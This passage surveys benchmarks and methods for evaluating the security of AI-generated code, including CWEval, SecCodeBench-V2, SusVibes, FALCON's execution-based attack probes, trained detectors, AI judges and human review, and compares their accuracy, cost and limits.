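*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. Each task has a precise description that never mentions security, along with functional tests, security tests and at least two reference programs. All of them pass the functional tests, but only the secure one also passes the security tests. This shows that working code can contain the weakness and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality.

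The security tests check more than return values. If an attacker might stall a program, the test sets a time limit. For memory errors in C, a tool reports invalid memory access while the program runs. For SQL injection, the test checks what happened to the data.

Peng and colleagues avoided static analysers, and they illustrate why with a CodeQL rule for incomplete checks of web addresses. The rule caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. They also found that CyberSecEval's own detector flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 insecure samples, which they attribute to incomplete snippets with syntax errors and missing dependencies.

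*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 98 cases based on vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal software, which models are less likely to have seen in training. The model writes or repairs one function inside a complete project. If the function fails its functional tests, the model receives the error messages and gets up to three more attempts by default. Only functions that pass go on to the security tests.

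SusVibes has the largest tasks of the three. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built it from feature requests that human programmers had once implemented with vulnerable code in open-source projects. An AI agent has to add the same feature to the project. The reference solutions change 172 lines on average, compared with 10 in CWEval.

| | CWEval | SecCodeBench-V2 | SusVibes |
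|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 119 | 98 | 186 |
| CWE types | 31 | 22 | 77 |
| Languages | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | C, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python | Python |
| What the model does | Writes a short program | Writes or repairs one function | Adds a feature to a project |
| Best score without FALCON | 70% | 65% | 28% |

The scores in the last row come from Le and colleagues, who tested several models in October 2026. For the first two benchmarks, the scores are Claude Opus 4.8's joint rates, calculated from the published results for each language. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved 83 of the 119 CWEval tasks, but Opus 4.7 solved 10 of the 19 Go tasks and Opus 4.8 solved only 5, so the benchmark is too small to compare models on one language. On SecCodeBench-V2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77% in Java and 21% in Go. More than half of the cases are in Java, so the overall score mostly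 reflects that language.

The SusVibes score is the share of tasks on which GPT-5.4 met the benchmark's security criterion when run in OpenCode, one of three agent programs that let the model read files and run commands. With OpenCode, 93% of its solutions met the functional criterion and 28% met the security criterion. With another agent program, SWE-agent, the same model reached 54% and 18%, so a SusVibes score depends on both the model and the agent program. When Zhao and colleagues introduced the benchmark, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet met the functional criterion on 57% of the tasks and the security criterion on 11.8%.

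Part of the gap between function and security comes from the benchmark's scoring rule. Averaged over the three agent programs, GPT-5.4's solutions passed 78% of the individual security tests, but only 20% of the tasks met the security criterion, which allows few failures. A strict criterion makes sense because an attacker needs only one vulnerability. The low scores also fit Wu and colleagues' results on the Last Secure Code Benchmark, where the best agent reached a joint rate of 25% without a security reminder.

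### What it means to pass

Passing a security test shows only that a program withstood the attacks in that test. Chen and colleagues warn that it may still be exploitable through inputs their tests don't try. Similarly, Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes functional tests "functionally plausible" instead of correct. Each CWEval task tests for only one weakness. The repaired account function could pass a test for SQL injection and still reveal private addresses.

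The tests can be faulty too. Santos de Moura and colleagues had to make three minor fixes to CWEval's tests before using them. Tests can err in both directions, as an example from SecCodeBench-V2 shows. The model has to repair a Go function that uses the system's `ping` command to measure how quickly a server answers. The security tests are thorough. They call the function with at least eight variants of server names that contain an extra command, and check whether that command ran.

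The functional tests are much weaker. When the function returns an error, they only log it, so a function that started `ping` safely and always returned zero would pass all three and count as a secure solution. One of the tests also requires a particular internet server to answer within 10 milliseconds, so a correct function could fail on a computer too far from that server.

Some weaknesses produce no behaviour that a test can easily check. A password written into the source code, for example, doesn't stop a program from working normally. For such cases, Chen and colleagues have an odd number of AI judges read the code and take a majority vote.

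Good tests also take a lot of expert work. Peng and colleagues say that limited staff kept CWEval to 119 tasks, and for SecCodeBench-V2, security experts wrote every test and reviewed it twice. That much work is practical for a benchmark that many researchers reuse, but an ordinary developer who asks a model for a new function has no such tests.

### How FALCON generates and judges attacks

Le and colleagues' method, FALCON, tries to fill this gap by having a language model write the attacks. The model reads the task and the new code, then writes short scripts, called probes, that call the code with hostile inputs. The model doesn't have to predict the correct result. FALCON runs each probe in an isolated environment and records the program's output, errors and other behaviour, such as attempts to open a network connection.

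A verifier then judges the recording in up to three stages. It first checks for crashes caused by memory errors. Next, it applies 21 fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack, such as a marked secret appearing in the program's output. If the rules are inconclusive, a language model reads the recording without seeing the source code.

A badly written probe could produce false evidence of a vulnerability, for instance by replacing the function it is supposed to attack. FALCON therefore discards any probe that interferes with the code in this way or never reaches it. In tests on SusVibes, it discarded 11% of 24,515 probes. If no valid probe remains, FALCON reports "no evidence" instead of "secure", although both results receive the same reward in reinforcement learning.

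To measure the verifier's accuracy, Le and colleagues used programs that three GPT models had written for CWEval.

| Detector | What it examines | Insecure cases flagged | Secure cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Source code | 70.1% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Source code | 73.1% | 37.3% | 67.2% |
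| GPT-5.2 | Recording | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| FALCON, fixed stages only | Recording | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| FALCON with GPT-5-mini | Recording | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.7% |

CodeQL's recall here is 34%, and the published rates imply a precision of about 67%. Firouzi and Ghafari found the same values using human labels on GPT-4o's Python programs. The agreement may be partly luck, but it makes one team's labels or tests a less likely explanation for the low recall.

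FALCON's accuracy in the table measures only how well it recognises whether an attack succeeded. The researchers ran the programs on CWEval's own test inputs, for which they already knew the correct verdict, so FALCON did not have to find the attacks. CodeQL and the AI judges that read source code had no recording of an attack. The table shows that judging recorded behaviour is much easier than judging source code, but it does not show how many weaknesses FALCON would find in a new program.

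In another experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote code for the 119 CWEval tasks, and several models then attacked it. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, one probe per task produced at least one apparent violation on 24 tasks. Asking for 10 to 20 probes per task raised that number to 48, so a single-probe test would have passed half of those 48 programs.

Some of the additional violations may be false alarms, because a single wrong verdict is enough to flag a program. If the verifier wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless recordings and its errors were independent, it would flag about a third of secure programs over 15 probes. Errors probably cluster in the same programs, so the real share should be lower.

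A pass from FALCON depends on how good the attacking model is, not only on how many probes it uses. GPT-5.4 flagged 32 tasks with an average of four probes each, while the small model GPT-OSS-20B flagged only 20 with slightly more probes. Running the code and generating probes also takes longer than a static scan, and some programs can't run outside their normal environment.

### Trained detectors

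A trained detector reads source code, like an analyser, but learns from labelled examples instead of following written rules. It doesn't need code that compiles, and it can cover any weakness that has enough examples. Wu and colleagues built the detector in SecCoderX from the language model Qwen3-8B. They trained it on GPT-4.1's explanations of why code was or wasn't vulnerable, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts.

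The detector's 59% precision and 81% recall across four datasets give it a slightly higher combined score than GPT-4.1, which averaged 59% and 76%. Whether this is good depends on how many of the samples were vulnerable. Such datasets typically contain vulnerable code alongside its patched version. If half of the test samples were vulnerable, the detector would have wrongly flagged more than half of the secure ones.

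The results also vary widely between datasets. Precision was 73% on R2Vul, which supplied the examples for the detector's last stage of training, but 50% on PrimeVul, where recall was 81%. If PrimeVul's test samples were half secure and half insecure, a precision of 50% would mean that the detector flagged both kinds about equally often, so its verdicts would barely help to tell them apart.

These figures are for a detector that receives the expected CWE type, so it doesn't have to search for every possible weakness. Without this hint, average precision fell from 59% to 54% and recall from 81% to 79%. The hint mainly prevents false alarms, perhaps because the detector can ignore other lines that look risky.

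SecCoderX can provide the hint because Wu and colleagues generated each training prompt with a particular weakness in mind. A developer who asks for an ordinary function usually doesn't know which weakness to expect. The hint may also cause the detector to miss a different weakness, and the program would then receive the reward for secure code.

A correct hint doesn't help every detector. FALCON's attacker flagged 32 tasks without a hint, 31 when Le and colleagues told it which weakness to look for, and 20 when they gave it a wrong hint. Apparently GPT-5.4 could already work out the likely weakness from the task, while a smaller model that reads only code benefits more from a hint.

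### AI judges

General-purpose language models can judge code without special training, but they can raise so many false alarms that they are useless. Dai and colleagues asked two models about the 21 insecure and 21 secure programs in their hand-checked sample. Llama 3.3 70B flagged every program. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 20 of the insecure programs and 18 of the secure ones. It reported that one program leaked sensitive information through its log, although the program had no logging.

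Llama's recall was 100% only because it gave every program the same verdict, so its verdicts could not be used to identify which programs needed repair. Dai and colleagues therefore left both judges out of their combined security scores.

A majority vote wouldn't have helped here. Both models wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 21 secure programs, so they would have outvoted any third judge on those. SecCodeBench-V2's panel may do better because it uses stronger models or easier questions, but Chen and colleagues don't report how often its verdicts are correct.

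In an experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a frontier model detected only slightly more insecure programs than static analysers did. Four analysers together flagged 18% of the working programs that were insecure and wrongly flagged 12% of the secure ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, flagged 21% of the insecure programs. The improvement may be small partly because some of the execution tests enforce a limit that the prompt never mentions, so no judge could know about it.

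The same study shows that AI judges can be better at comparing programs than at giving an absolute verdict. The study's method, SPLASH, instructs a language model to read a finished program once as a security reviewer and once as a style reviewer. It then calculates how likely the model would be to reproduce each part of the code under each instruction. If a part is unlikely only under the security instruction, this suggests a weakness there.

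In 120 sets of working programs, each containing both secure and insecure solutions to the same task, SPLASH chose a secure program 77% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% for random choice. The uncertainty ranges for SPLASH and GPT-5.6 Sol overlap, so SPLASH may not be better. Asking the smaller model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B whether each program was vulnerable worked nearly as well as SPLASH, at 75%. Comparing programs within one task is easier because they all face the same requirements, including the hidden ones, but it doesn't show whether the chosen program is safe enough to use.

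Cost is a smaller obstacle than accuracy. Rahman and colleagues paid $7.30 per 1,000 programs for verdicts from GPT-5.6 Sol. Le and colleagues report a cost of $1.23 per example for GPT-5.2. That figure is more likely the total for all 119 tasks, or about one cent each, because $1.23 for a verdict of about 1,600 tokens would be nearly $800 per million tokens.

### Human review

Human reviewers can consider what the code is for and recognise a missing permission check that no rule describes, but they are slow. At an assumed five minutes per program, reading the 1,080 programs in the study by Firouzi and Ghafari would take 90 hours.

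Human review is too slow to serve as a direct reward in training. In the reinforcement learning experiments by Le and colleagues, the model went through 655 tasks 50 times and wrote 8 programs per task each time, for a total of 262,000 programs. At the same assumed speed, a single reviewer would need more than ten working years for one training run.

Reviewers agreed much more closely when judging one named weakness (a kappa of 0.94 for Firouzi and Ghafari) than when judging any exploitable vulnerability (0.36 for Lunghi and colleagues). But a program that Firouzi and Ghafari labelled secure may contain a serious weakness of another type, so the 39% that their reviewers judged insecure is probably lower than the share with any weakness. Those reviewers, a doctoral student and a master's student working under a faculty expert, also examined GPT-4o's own critiques of the programs, which may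 have helped them notice problems but could also have influenced their verdicts.

Software can save reviewers time by pointing them to the vulnerable code. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement among its top three in 85% of insecure programs. However, Rahman and colleagues identified these statements from static analysers' findings in programs that had failed a security test, so the result doesn't show how well SPLASH locates weaknesses that analysers miss. In a test that needed no analyser, on 808 pairs of reference programs, SPLASH ranked the changed line first 77% of the time.

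### Combining the methods

The best-supported recommendation is to test function and security on the same programs, as Dai and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both advise. SafeCoder's developers reported much safer code from CodeLlama-7B with no loss of function. On CWEval, however, SafeCoder reduced the share of programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 14% to 7%. Among the programs that worked, the share that were secure rose only slightly, from about 45% to 48%.

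Dai and colleagues also recommend using several analysers, since each finds weaknesses that others miss. The evidence for this is mixed. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, CodeQL added only four percentage points to Semgrep's recall. Combining detectors that work differently looks more promising. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, Rahman and colleagues flagged 18% of insecure programs with static analysers, 32% with SPLASH, and 37% with both.

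For benchmarks, Chen and colleagues recommend running functional tests first and attacks second, and using a panel of AI judges only where tests can't decide. This order keeps most useless programs from counting as secure, provided the functional tests are good enough. The case for the AI judges is weaker, because nobody has published a comparison of the panel with human experts.

Le and colleagues found that training with FALCON and REAL's analyser together worked better than training with either alone, which supports combining an analyser with execution. This is direct experimental evidence, but it comes from one team and one set of Python tasks.

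Firouzi and Ghafari propose a system that keeps people in the process without asking them to solve the same problem repeatedly. Tools and language models would check the code first, and experts would review the report. If the experts disagreed with it, at least two of them would have to approve the correction before the system stored it and gave it to the model for similar tasks. They base the proposal partly on the finding that GPT-4o repaired the faulty redirect check once a prompt mentioned the relevant risk. They haven't tested the system itself, so it's unclear how often a correction to one program would help with the next.
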